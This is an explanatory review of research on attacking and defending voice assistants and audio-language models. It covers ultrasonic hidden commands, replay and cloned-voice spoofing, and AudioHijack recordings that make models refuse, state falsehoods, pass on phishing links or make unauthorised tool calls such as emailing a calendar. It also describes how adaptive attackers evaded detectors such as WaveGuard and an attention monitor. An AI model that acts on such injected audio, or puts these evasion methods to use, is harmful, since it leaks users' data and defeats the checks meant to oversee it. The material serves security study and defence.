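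If the ultrasound is gone, a detector has to use the remaining speech. Zhang and colleagues noticed that speech recovered from ultrasound differs from ordinary recordings between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They trained a classifier on 15 audio features, and it labelled every test sample correctly.

That perfect score comes from 14 samples, seven of them attacks. A detector that misses one attack in five would still catch all seven about 21 percent of the time. The samples also varied little, since each was the phrase "Hey Siri" spoken by one of 12 synthetic voices from two speech engines. The result shows that a difference exists, but it is weak evidence of how reliably a phone could detect it in daily use.

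Roy and colleagues built a better-tested detector around the m² term in the equation above. Squaring a voice signal leaves some energy below 50 Hz, where human speech has almost none. Fans and wind also produce low rumbles, so a detector that measured only this energy raised false alarms. Unlike fan noise, though, the rumble left by an attack rises and falls with the voice.

The team then tried to defeat its own detector with 3,500 random noises and 500 carefully designed distortions. Noise below 50 Hz can hide the match between rumble and voice, but it also adds energy in that range, which the detector measures. To cancel the rumble exactly, the attacker would need to know how sound travels from the loudspeaker to that microphone. Some of the disguised attacks still came too close to genuine speech, so the team added a third measure based on how lopsided the recorded wave is. Because m²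 is never negative, it makes the wave's peaks higher on one side than on the other.

With all three measures, the detector caught 98 percent of attacks, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. Roy and colleagues could not prove that it would catch every attack. Xia and colleagues later wrote that specially crafted signals, such as their own near-ultrasound, can evade existing software detectors, including this one. Void, a liveness detector from 2020, also detects inaudible commands.

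Liu and colleagues object that an alarm may come after the phone has carried out the command, and that switching off the microphone in response also shuts out the owner. They propose jamming the attack instead, by having the phone's loudspeaker continuously play a faint, inaudible interfering signal. When an ultrasonic command arrives, its carrier mixes with this signal inside the microphone. This brings both the command and the interference into the audible range, where the interference garbles the command. Without an attack, there is no carrier to mix with, so the interference does not disturb the owner's speech.

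In tests at 50 cm, jamming blocked more than 98 percent of attempts with each of three ultrasonic attacks, including DolphinAttack, and the assistants still responded to normal speech. Jamming requires no new hardware, but the phone has to play the signal constantly.

### Phones since 2017

Later tests suggest the weakness has persisted. Xia and colleagues attacked 17 devices, and only the iPhone 6 Plus, by then almost a decade old, resisted completely.

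Liu and colleagues tested six phones, including the iPhone 13 and two models from 2024, the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6. They fixed a transmitter under a table and sent ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack imitated the owner's voice, using a recording of about five seconds. The median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8 percent across the phones. SurfingAttack, a tabletop attack from 2020, still worked, but its median rate did not exceed 74 percent.

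Ling and colleagues successfully sent near-ultrasound signals to an iPhone 14 Pro and a Redmi Note 12, and 32 listeners could not reliably tell whether the background sound contained the hidden signal. Earlier ultrasonic attacks had mostly delivered short commands, but this one delivered longer instructions to language models, including some that process sound directly. The extra length matters because an agent can act on free-form requests. AudioAgentSecurity, a 2026 test of voice agents, therefore includes ultrasonic samples.

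All of these were controlled experiments by researchers. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in their survey that nobody had yet openly carried out an out-of-band attack outside a laboratory. The newest phones tested date from 2024, so the tests don't show whether manufacturers have changed the microphones in later models.

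## Void (2020): checking that a command comes from a live speaker

Garbled commands, ultrasonic commands and the Burger King advertisement all came from loudspeakers. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) describes a liveness detector that checks whether a command came from a loudspeaker instead of looking for any particular attack.

Void mainly addresses the replay attack, in which someone records a victim's command and plays it back to the victim's device. The attack takes almost no skill, and checking for the owner's voice offers little protection because the recording is of the owner's voice.

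### Telling a mouth from a loudspeaker

The Void team talked to speech recognition engineers at a large company whose voice assistant had millions of users. The engineers typically rejected any check that added 100 milliseconds or more to the response, and they expected a single graphics processor to handle 100 or more voice sessions at once. They also wanted an equal error rate of about 10 percent or lower. The winner of ASVspoof 2017, a public competition for replay detectors, had reached 6.7 percent, but only by running three models together, two of them deep neural networks.

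Void separates a command into its frequencies and adds up the power at each one over the whole command. In the paper's example, about 70 percent of a live voice's power lies below 1 kHz, whereas a phone's loudspeaker reaches 70 percent only at about 4 kHz, possibly because cheap hardware boosts some frequency ranges. As frequency increases, the running total of power climbs steeply and then levels off for the live voice, but rises in a nearly straight line for the phone. Void measures this straightness with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfectly straight line. It was 0.80 for the live voice and 0.97 for the phone.

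Good standalone loudspeakers don't have this flaw, so Void also examines the peaks at low frequencies. A live voice has many sharp peaks below about 2 kHz, and the same sentence played through an expensive loudspeaker has fewer. Void records the number, positions and spread of the tall peaks. To cover the wider frequency range, it also uses a set of coefficients that predict each instant of the sound from the instants just before it.

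Together these measurements make 97 numbers, or features. A single support vector machine, a fairly simple model that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then labels the command as live or replayed. On the team's server, Void needed 35 milliseconds and 2 megabytes of memory per command. One of the winning entry's neural networks, which the team rebuilt for comparison, needed 270 milliseconds and 304 megabytes.

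### Two datasets, two error rates

Ahmed and colleagues tested Void on their own recordings and on the competition's public ones.

| | Own recordings | ASVspoof 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 255,173 | 18,030 |
| People | 120 | 42 |
| Loudspeakers and other playback devices | 15 | 26 |
| Test method | Tenfold cross-validation | Separate test set with 24 new people |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Equal error rate | 0.3% | 11.6% |

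Much of the gap probably comes from the test method. Cross-validation divided the team's own recordings at random, so the classifier had already trained on the same people and loudspeakers it was tested on. In the competition data, it trained on 18 people and was tested on 24 others. It also had far fewer training examples, 4,724 compared with roughly 230,000.

The competition's playback equipment was also harder to detect. Twelve of its 26 devices were professional ones, such as studio monitors, which distort sound very little. Void caught only 81.1 percent of replays from one studio monitor, but at least 98.6 percent from each of the five loudspeakers for which the team reported separate results in its own data.

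In another experiment, Void made more errors when the voices and loudspeakers differed more from those in its training data. The researchers trained it on 20 men's voices and a single loudspeaker. Its equal error rate was 0.04 percent with 20 other men and the same loudspeaker, but 4.8 percent with 20 women and two new loudspeakers.

Void performed better in new rooms. The team replayed its voice samples around an office building, near lifts, dining areas and meeting rooms, and Void detected 96.2 percent of almost 120,000 replays. But the voices and at least three of the five loudspeakers were not new.

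Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness when they rebuilt Void for *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*. They measured an accuracy of 98.81 percent on their own indoor recordings, but 84.37 percent on an external collection that included outdoor and vehicle recordings. Void's 11.6 percent error rate on the ASVspoof data is therefore the more realistic figure for a detector that has to work in unfamiliar homes. Even that may be slightly too low, because the Void team tried four kinds of classifier on the data and reported the best result. The other three had error rates between 15.8 and 23.4 percent.

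### Attacks other than plain replay

Ahmed and colleagues also trained Void on all their own recordings and tested it against more elaborate attacks.

| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden (garbled) commands | 1,250 | 99.7% |
| Inaudible (ultrasonic) commands | 311 | 100% |
| Synthetic speech through loudspeakers | 15,446 | 90.2% |
| Replays while two people chat nearby | 3,600 | 98.2% |
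| Equalised replays, the harder of two versions | 430 | 86.3% |

Void does well on hidden commands because garbling adds noise, which spreads power more evenly over the frequencies. The test was fairly easy, though, because the team made the garbled samples from its own replay recordings, which it had also used to train the classifier. The ultrasonic result is more impressive because all 311 commands had worked on an Amazon Echo Dot, but they all came from one ultrasonic loudspeaker.

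The synthetic speech imitated only one person, and the team called the result preliminary. Void detects the loudspeaker that plays the speech rather than signs of synthesis, so the figure is little evidence of how it would perform on synthetic audio that reaches a system as a file.

In the test closest to an adaptive attack, Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the balance of frequencies in recordings to make them resemble live speech. Void missed about one in seven of these equalised replays. The researchers argue that a better disguise would take considerable expertise, because loudspeakers add low-frequency distortion that an attacker can't easily control.

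*When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (2020) describes a more systematic attack, which corrects replays for the loudspeaker's own distortion. The corrected replays got past eight detection methods that the researchers had rebuilt. One family of detectors could catch more than 96 percent of ordinary replays, but at most 38.74 percent of the corrected ones. This undermines any detector that relies on the frequency balance at a single microphone, and Void relies heavily on it.

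### One attack in 10,000 commands

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 commands, one of which is an attack, and Void runs at the threshold where its two error rates are equal.

| | At 0.3% | At 11.6% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,999 genuine commands | about 30 | about 1,160 |
| Chance of catching the attack | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| Alarms that are real | about 1 in 31 | about 1 in 1,300 |

Even at the lower rate, almost all alarms are false. At the higher rate, a security team that investigated every alarm would waste nearly all its time.

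A single user would notice the false alarms much less. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that about 90 percent of people who use mobile assistants give fewer than 20 commands a month. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, they would lose at most about one command a month, and at 11.6 percent a little over two. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. For that check, the team suggests a spoken password, which seems a poor choice against an attacker who records the victim's speech. Entering a PIN on the phone would be safer but not hands-free.

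Smart speakers at home are a different case because televisions and radios often play speech near them. A larger share of Void's alarms would therefore be correct, and ignoring the television is useful even when nobody is attacking. Void detected 99.4 percent of the commands that the team played through a smart TV, so it might well have stopped the Burger King advertisement.

### Several microphones, or sensors on the body

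An attacker can shape a recording to resemble a live voice at one microphone. Doing this for several microphones at once is harder, because the differences between the signals they pick up depend on the physical source of the sound. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) gives this as a main reason to use microphone arrays, which many smart speakers already contain.

Meng and colleagues built a detector called ArrayID around a ring of six or eight microphones. It measures how much the channels differ from one another at each frequency. When a user walks around, some microphones become nearer and others farther, but the overall spread of distances hardly changes, so the measurement stays stable. ArrayID was 99.84 percent accurate on the team's own recordings and 97.78 percent accurate on the outside collection, where Void scored 84.37 percent. It detected between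 92.7 and 100 percent of distortion-corrected replays, depending on the loudspeaker.

Its accuracy fell to 92.97 percent for people whose voices were not in the training data, and to 74.53 percent for the worst-affected person. Background noise of 65 decibels reduced accuracy to 86.3 percent. On a desktop computer, processing took 120 milliseconds with six microphones and 380 with eight, which is over the engineers' limit. Meng and colleagues expect cloud servers to be faster.

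*VoShield*, by Yang, Cui and Zheng, distinguishes a person from a loudspeaker by comparing the sound energy at two microphones. A mouth changes size during speech, which changes the pattern in which it sends out sound, so the ratio of energy between the microphones fluctuates. The ratio is steadier with a loudspeaker because its opening stays the same size. Taking a ratio also cancels out the volume of the voice. VoShield had an equal error rate of 2.0 percent.

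Microphone arrays make replay detection less dependent on the room, but the room still affects it. According to *Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (2026), the recording environment alters the cues that reveal a replay, so a detector has to learn each new environment without forgetting the old ones. Storing users' past recordings for retraining is undesirable because speech is biometric data. Only one public dataset contains real multi-microphone replays, so researchers also have little to test on.

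A wearable device can check whether a voice command comes from its wearer's body. An earlier system that matched speech to vibrations on the user's skin detected about 97 percent of attacks, but Ahmed and colleagues objected that people would have to buy and wear extra hardware. That objection applies less to smart glasses, whose owners already wear the hardware.

In *AuthGlass*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted a pair of glasses with 14 ordinary microphones and two that pick up vibrations through the nose. They recorded 42 people, then replayed the recordings through a loudspeaker at six positions and through a dummy head with an artificial mouth. Their detector learns only from genuine speech and models how a wearer's voice spreads along the frame. With well-chosen microphones, it was more than 96 percent accurate even against the dummy head. Void was among the methods that lost the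 most accuracy when tested on attack setups missing from their training data.

The result does not yet transfer to glasses on sale. When Xu and colleagues used only the microphone positions found on Ray-Ban Meta or Rokid glasses, accuracy against the dummy fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Their faster version still took about 1.5 seconds on a small computer, and they recorded everyone in a quiet room. Bone vibration does not prove that a speaker is live, because loud sound in the air also shakes the sensor. One existing method that compared airborne and bone-conducted sound scored about 50 percent on unfamiliar attacks.

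### Speaker verification after voice cloning

Liveness detection accepts any person in the room, including a visitor. **Speaker verification** addresses this gap by comparing the voice with a stored sample of the owner's, but it depends on voices being hard to copy.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free tools, using 20 minutes of speech per speaker. They set their verification model to accept a wrong speaker only once in 10,000 attempts. The clones passed in 43.1, 56.2 and 82.7 percent of attempts, depending on the tool. The paper's summary refers to commercial verification systems, but these rates come from a model the researchers trained themselves.

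These rates may not be higher than earlier ones. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists an attack with early cloning tools that passed 80 to 90 percent of the time. But cloning has become much easier. One of the three tools in the 2026 study needs as little as half a minute of speech and about ten minutes of training.

A separate detector can look for signs that speech is synthetic, but like Void, it does worse on unfamiliar material. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on speech from the tools it was trained on and 24.84 percent on a small test set from eight other tools.

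Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker makes it harder for such detectors to catch, because the playback masks the traces of synthesis. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) found that detectors trained on existing datasets averaged only 59.6 percent accuracy on replayed audio. But playback also leaves traces of the loudspeaker, which liveness detectors rely on. Cloning therefore weakens speaker verification more than liveness detection, as long as the attacker has to use a loudspeaker.

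*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two tests by training a detector to judge separately whether a human or a machine produced the speech and whether a loudspeaker replayed it. On EchoFake's data, five other detectors had equal error rates of 0.13 to 1.68 percent in familiar conditions and 7.26 to 21.72 percent with new voices, cloning tools and devices. The combined detector's rate in the new conditions was 3.05 percent. That is a large improvement, but it would still produce about 305 false alarms in the 10,000-command example. The detector also did much worse on a different dataset, so Void's problem with unfamiliar equipment remains unsolved.

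### When the agent expects a recording

A phone agent that accepts commands only from someone speaking nearby can still use liveness detection to block replayed recordings, cloned voices and many hidden commands, whatever their wording. The check can also block legitimate users with speech impairments who talk through a device with a loudspeaker.

The check doesn't work for content such as voicemail. A strict test would reject every message, because all of them are recordings. Void would probably be less consistent, because it looks for traces of a loudspeaker, and a caller who speaks directly into a phone leaves none. It could accept a stranger's spoken order to forward bank statements and flag a harmless recording of a video meeting in which colleagues' voices came out of a laptop. A more accurate detector would have the same problem, because detecting a loudspeaker doesn't show whether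 the words are hostile.

An agent could instead use liveness to decide which audio counts as a command, accepting orders only from live speech at the user's own device and treating everything else as material to analyse. But language models do not reliably keep commands separate from such material. A live bystander who talks over the user would also pass the test, and telling the user from the bystander without a stored voice sample is a different task from detecting live speech.

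Images and documents have no close equivalent of a live voice, because a photograph or PDF is always a record, usually made by someone other than the user. A detector could look for signs that a picture shows a screen instead of a real scene, much as Void looks for signs of a loudspeaker, but users have good reasons to send screenshots and photographs of screens.

The nearest counterpart is a digital signature, which can show that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose a forged invoice, for example, if the agent already knew the supplier's key. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) similarly proposes that people treat anything they see or hear as possibly fake until they have verified it.

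Verifying who a file came from does not show that an agent should follow the instructions in it, though. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV and truthfully sign the file, and the signature will confirm only whose CV it is. A signature helps more when the user wants a file to count as a command, such as a photo of a handwritten to-do list for an agent to carry out. A signature from the user's phone would prove that the phone took the photo, but not that the user wrote everything on the list.

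## AudioHijack (2026): instructions hidden in ordinary recordings

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered pictures and sound clips so that a chatbot followed an attacker's instructions when a user asked about the file. They attacked two open models: LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which accepts images and sound. In one example, a user asks PandaGPT to describe a sound and gets a phishing message in reply.

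Other altered files affected the rest of the conversation. Each time a chatbot replies, it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The team altered each file so that the model's first reply stated the attacker's instruction, worded as though the model had chosen to follow it. The instruction then stayed in the conversation history and influenced later replies. One clip made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy, and one picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate.

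The models could still answer questions about the altered files, so the user had less reason to suspect the files. The files contained no written or spoken instructions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried adding text to a picture or a voice to a clip, but this did not work on either model.

These attacks can work on a chatbot without internet access, because the user supplies the file. An attacker could send a picture in a marketing email or a clip as a voice message, then wait for someone to ask a chatbot about it.

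The paper gives examples but no success rates. The team set no limit on how much they changed a file and did not try to make the changes imperceptible. In every example, the user first asked for a description of the file and could read the attacker's instruction in the first reply. The models were fairly simple, and the attacks changed only what the models wrote. It remained unclear whether an attacker could hide the changes from a listener, make the attack work whatever the user asked, and get an agent to use its tools.

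### One recording for any request

Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The attacker alters a recording before it reaches the user. The user then gives the recording to a model with a typed or spoken request, which the attacker cannot see or change.

The alteration to the recording shifts the model's predictions so that its response begins with text the attacker chose. The model may then act on this text as if it came from the user. As in the 2023 attacks, the recording contains no hidden voice. In the voicemail example, the caller would talk only about a delivery, but when the user asked for a summary, the agent would respond with a tool call that sends an email.

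A guard that checks a separate transcript of the voicemail would probably find only the message about the delivery, because nobody speaks the malicious order. Chen and colleagues did not test such a guard. The attacker's text appears in the model's response, so a guard that checks responses has a better chance of stopping the attack if it runs before the tool does.

An attack prepared for one request often fails with another. Recordings prepared for a single request to Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, succeeded in 18 to 65 percent of trials with other requests, depending on the targeted misbehaviour. Recordings prepared for many requests succeeded in more than 77 percent of trials. Request length made little difference, although success fell slightly for requests longer than about 100 tokens.

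Converting an injection to sound does not by itself make it more effective. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes an experiment that converted written injections into ordinary synthetic speech while leaving the user's instructions as text. The attack success rate fell from 27.3 to 1.3 percent on GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5 to 15.8 percent on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The injections used fixed wording that was not adapted to speech, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the experiment suggests that AudioHijack succeeds because of its altered signal, since injections in plain speech often failed on these models.

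### How the alteration sounds

Small changes to a recording often sound like electronic noise, but AudioHijack shapes its changes to resemble reverberation, the faint echo a room adds to sound. Someone who plays the file should hear ordinary speech, music or background sound, as if recorded in a slightly echoing room.

Chen and colleagues used standard audio measurements to compare the altered recordings with their reference versions. The altered recordings had at least 700 times as much power as the difference between the two versions. Their altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a speech quality score that runs to about 4.5. Speech altered by two methods that were more conventional scored 1.18 and 2.23.

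The team added echo to the reference versions so that the scores would measure only distortion beyond natural reverberation. The scores therefore show that an altered recording resembles an echoing version of the original, not the original itself. A podcast's regular listeners might notice that the host sounds like they are in a different room, but few would suspect an attack.

The evaluation included no listeners, so how often people would notice the change to the recordings is still unknown. Attackers can misjudge what people hear, as the distorted "Call 911" of 2016 showed. AudioHijack has less to hide, because its recordings contain no spoken command to recognise.

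### Results on 13 open models

The team tested 13 large audio-language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three convert sound to discrete tokens, nine use continuous features and one combines both. The team designed the recordings to make the models claim they couldn't hear the audio, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link or adopt a new persona. Each model faced 100 new requests for each of ten target responses, for a total of 13,000 trials.

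The team used three commercial language models to judge whether each response showed the intended misbehaviour, and averaged their verdicts. The average success rate across the 13 models was between 84 and 94 percent, depending on the misbehaviour.

Three of the models could also use tools, so the team gave them functions for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with correct syntax and the details the attacker chose. Where the table gives a range, the team tried two formats for the attacker's text.

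| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The paper's summary reports average success rates of 79 to 96 percent on 13 models. Both ends of that range are averages for the three models with tools, 79 percent for emailing the calendar and 96 percent for one version of the web search. Voxtral-Mini lowered the calendar average, partly because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

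SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, with success rates between 15 and 42 percent. It has only 1,000 codes for representing sound, whereas GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, the other two models that use discrete tokens, each have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small codebook gives an attacker fewer ways to steer the model. Many slightly different sounds must share the same code, so a subtle change to the audio may have no effect.

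This doesn't make a small codebook a good defence. Results from one model are weak evidence, especially as SpeechGPT differs from the others in more than its codes. The attack also still worked in a substantial minority of trials, and coarser codes would discard detail that a model needs to understand tone, music and background sound.

VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni were more likely than other models to correct the planted falsehood later in the same response, which reduced the success rate for disinformation. A later correction cannot undo a tool call that the software has already run.

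The attack was less effective when it altered only a short stretch of a long recording. Its success rate at making Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim not to hear the audio fell from 97 percent in a one-minute clip to 58 percent in a ten-minute clip. Altering a longer stretch of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 percent, so length alone offers little protection.

### Transfer to Microsoft and Mistral

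Chen and colleagues also attacked three models through the commercial services of Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI, using recordings they had prepared on published models. Two of the targets, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, were close counterparts of models the team could run locally. The third, Mistral's Voxtral-Small, was a less direct match because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

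| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a new persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Uses a tool without authorisation | 58% | 65% | 41% |

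The attack on Voxtral-Small was least successful at phishing, probably because the model must reproduce a link exactly for it to work, whereas a refusal can be worded in many ways.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for the open models, because for each misbehaviour the team selected 50 trials that had already succeeded locally and repeated them on the commercial service. An attacker could also test a recording in advance but could not choose the user's request, so the success rate with an arbitrary user would probably be lower.

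The paper calls these systems production-grade voice agents, but the researchers accessed the models through APIs and defined the tools themselves. The results show that a commercial model will issue a harmful tool call in response to an altered recording, but not that a finished product, with its own permissions and checks, would carry out the call.

### What the attacker needs

To prepare a recording, the attacker needs access to the internals of the target model or a closely related one, such as a published version of a commercial model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between model families. A commercial model is therefore harder to attack this way if its company has published nothing similar.

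Preparing a one-minute clip for the smallest model took 32 minutes, whereas Carlini and colleagues needed 32 hours for a white-box command in 2016. The attacker can then use the same file against many users, whatever they ask the model.

The recording must also reach the model as a file. Chen and colleagues did not test recordings played through the air, where the loudspeaker, room and microphone would change the signal. DolphinAttack, by contrast, works only through a live microphone.

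Some coverage of the study overlooked this limit. In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian asks readers to imagine a podcast playing in the background that takes over a nearby smart speaker, and says the researchers showed this was possible, but they had tested neither smart speakers nor background playback. Christian also calls the altered audio completely undetectable to the human ear, a stronger claim than the paper's measurements support.

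An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, classifies the study as an "AI Incident" that caused direct harm. The researchers ran the open models on their own computers and used placeholder addresses for links and email, so the entry is not evidence of a real attack.

### Warning the model and asking it to review itself

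Liveness detection is as unsuitable for uploaded recordings as it is for voicemail. Chen and colleagues adapted four other defences and designed a fifth.

The simplest defense was an added prompt that explained the attack, gave one harmless example and one injected example, and told the model to ignore malicious instructions. The team tested it against recordings prepared for the unprotected Voxtral-Mini. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points in most categories, and by more for refusals and phishing links.

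This is a poor result even for a prompt warning, since the attacker had made no effort to overcome it. It is consistent with how the attack works, because the warning only adds more text and the recording already overrides the user's text. A warning against following instructions in the audio may also not help because the recording acts directly on what the model writes next and contains no instruction that the model could recognise and reject.

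The team also asked the model to compare its response with the user's request and report any mismatch. This self-review caught 28 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless responses. At that rate, a service that handles 2,000 harmless recordings a day would get about 80 false alarms.

Self-review worked better on openly malicious responses than on evasive ones. It almost never caught a model that falsely claimed to hear nothing or refused to help, because models also say such things for ordinary reasons. These attacks deny the user a service but don't leak data or send money, so missing them may matter less. For an agent with tools, the rate for unauthorised tool calls would be more informative than the overall 28 percent.

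### Disturbing the recording to see what changes

Attacks that subtly alter a signal depend on fine detail, so a slight distortion may break them while leaving ordinary speech intelligible. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to protect speech recognisers. It transcribes a recording, distorts it slightly and transcribes it again. If the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount, WaveGuard flags the recording as an attack.

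In one test, an attacker altered a recording of the sentence "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about" so that the recogniser transcribed it as a command to open a malicious website. After most of the distortions, the recogniser transcribed the original sentence almost word for word. An unaltered recording of the sentence produced the same transcript before and after distortion.

WaveGuard compares the transcripts by character error rate, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Hussain and colleagues tested each of five distortions against four existing attacks, and then against an adaptive attacker who had full knowledge of the recogniser and the detector and tried to make both transcripts show the same malicious command.

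| Distortion | AUC, existing attacks | AUC, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 0.91–1.00 | 0.31 |
| Round each sample to fewer levels | 0.92–1.00 | 0.11 |
| Filter the frequencies | 0.92–1.00 | 0.45 |
| Rebuild the sound from a Mel spectrogram | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rebuild the sound by linear prediction | 0.91–1.00 | 0.94 |

The adaptive attacker defeated the first three distortions with fairly quiet changes. An AUC below 0.5 means the attacks typically looked more stable than harmless recordings, so the detector was worse than guessing.

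The other two distortions resisted the attack because they discard the original waveform and build a new one from a compact description of the speech. One uses a Mel spectrogram, which records the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear them. The other uses linear prediction, as Void does, which estimates each instant of sound from those just before it. The attacker could defeat them only by making the changes so loud that a listener would easily notice them.

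WaveGuard therefore looked like a promising defence for newer models too. It needs no retraining, and on an ordinary processor even the slowest distortion took about 0.8 seconds, compared with at least 2.5 seconds for recognition. If the two transcriptions run in parallel, only the distortion adds delay.

Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to large audio-language models and tested it against AudioHijack with four of the five distortions. Every AUC was below 0.6, not much better than chance.

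Part of the problem is that the new models don't necessarily produce a transcript. A recogniser has one correct answer for a clear recording, so its transcripts of harmless speech should match before and after distortion. A model that summarises a meeting may give two different summaries that are both right. Character error rate is useless here, so the researchers compared the model's *logits*, the scores it gives to each possible next token. They think these scores are too unstable to be a reliable signal. Harmless recordings can then also appear to change after distortion, which removes the contrast that WaveGuard depends on.

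The alteration is also harder to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest that the distortions leave much of its echo-like structure intact, which seems plausible because ordinary echo also survives a lower sampling rate or a modest filter.

The retest changed the target model, the attack and the measurement at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the result. It also left out the Mel spectrogram, which had done best against the adaptive attacker in 2021. The result is evidence against this adaptation of WaveGuard, but not against every defence that disturbs a recording.

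The team got better results by hiding some of the audio tokens from the model and again comparing its logits with and without the change. This approach, adapted from a text defence called UniGuardian, reached an AUC between 0.71 and 0.85, with higher scores when the team hid fewer tokens. The model was so confident in its response to an altered recording that losing part of the audio made little difference.

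Token masking had equal error rates between 21 and 36 percent. Even at 21 percent, a service that receives 2,000 harmless recordings a day would wrongly flag about 420 of them and miss about one attack in five. Token masking could at most be used to select recordings for a more accurate check.

### Watching the model's attention

The most effective defence used the model's **attention weights**, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction of the next one. Chen and colleagues found that an altered recording shifts attention weight from the user's request to the recording itself.

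For each part of the model that computes attention, the detector subtracts the attention on the request from the attention on the recording. It reduces these differences to a few numbers and uses a simple classifier to separate normal patterns from suspicious ones. It caught 93 percent of attacks, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct.

The team then tested an adaptive attacker, using recordings that drew less attention to themselves. Recall fell to 69 percent, and the share of alarms that were correct fell to 90 percent. The attack success rate also fell, by up to 10 percentage points, because stronger steering makes an attack more reliable but easier to detect.

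That trade-off favours the attacker here, who loses at most a tenth of all trials but evades the detector in nearly a third of attacks instead of 7 percent. An attacker who can send many recordings would accept that loss. The experiment tried only a modest adaptation, and someone who optimised directly against the classifier might evade it more often.

In the first test, 98 percent of the detector's alarms were correct. If half the recordings in that test were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, the service with 2,000 recordings would get about 38 false alarms a day, still far fewer than with token masking.

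The provider of a commercial model would also have to run the attention-monitoring detector itself, because developers who use the model through its API normally see only the response, not the attention weights. The detector works on tokens the model has already generated, so an agent would need to wait for the result before running a tool call.

### The companies' replies

Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to Microsoft and Mistral before publication and sent them examples of the attack. According to CyberInsider, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a statement that Christian quotes, Microsoft thanked the researchers, described the study as a test of "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and said that developers can add further layers of protection to their applications.

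Microsoft is right that the study did not test complete applications, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. But in its statement, Microsoft doesn't identify a protection that stops the attack, and it leaves much of the defense to developers, who can't inspect the model's attention.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of voice agents, *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, that protecting one stage does not necessarily secure the whole path from sound to action. For example, a system can recognise speech correctly without establishing who spoke or whether that person may give orders. They recommend testing the deployed system from the microphone through to the action, including anything it stores in memory and uses later.

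Research since May has extended both the attacks and the defences. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) studies injected speech that overlaps with the user's voice and tries to separate the two. Two papers from the autumn try to make the audio encoder more robust.

### Strengthening the encoder

Developers often fine-tune a published speech model, training it further for their own language or task. An attack prepared on the published model may still work on the fine-tuned version, much as AudioHijack's attacks on open models also worked on commercial ones. *TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes a defence for fine-tuned speech recognisers and compares it with two methods that clean the audio before recognition.

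The comparison used the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words for every 100 words spoken. With attacked Portuguese recordings, the rate was 62.5 percent after an ordinary noise remover, 54.4 percent after a more elaborate method of purifying the sound, and 21.7 percent with the new defence. The noise remover left clean speech mostly intact but did little to stop the attack.

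*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows that deliberate changes to speech can disrupt an encoder far more than random noise does. Small changes designed to disrupt several encoders at once raised the word error rate of a recogniser based on HuBERT, one of those encoders, to 193 percent. Rates can exceed 100 percent because a recogniser can add words that nobody said. Random noise of the same energy produced a rate of only 10 percent, so a model that copes well with a noisy café may still be easy to attack.

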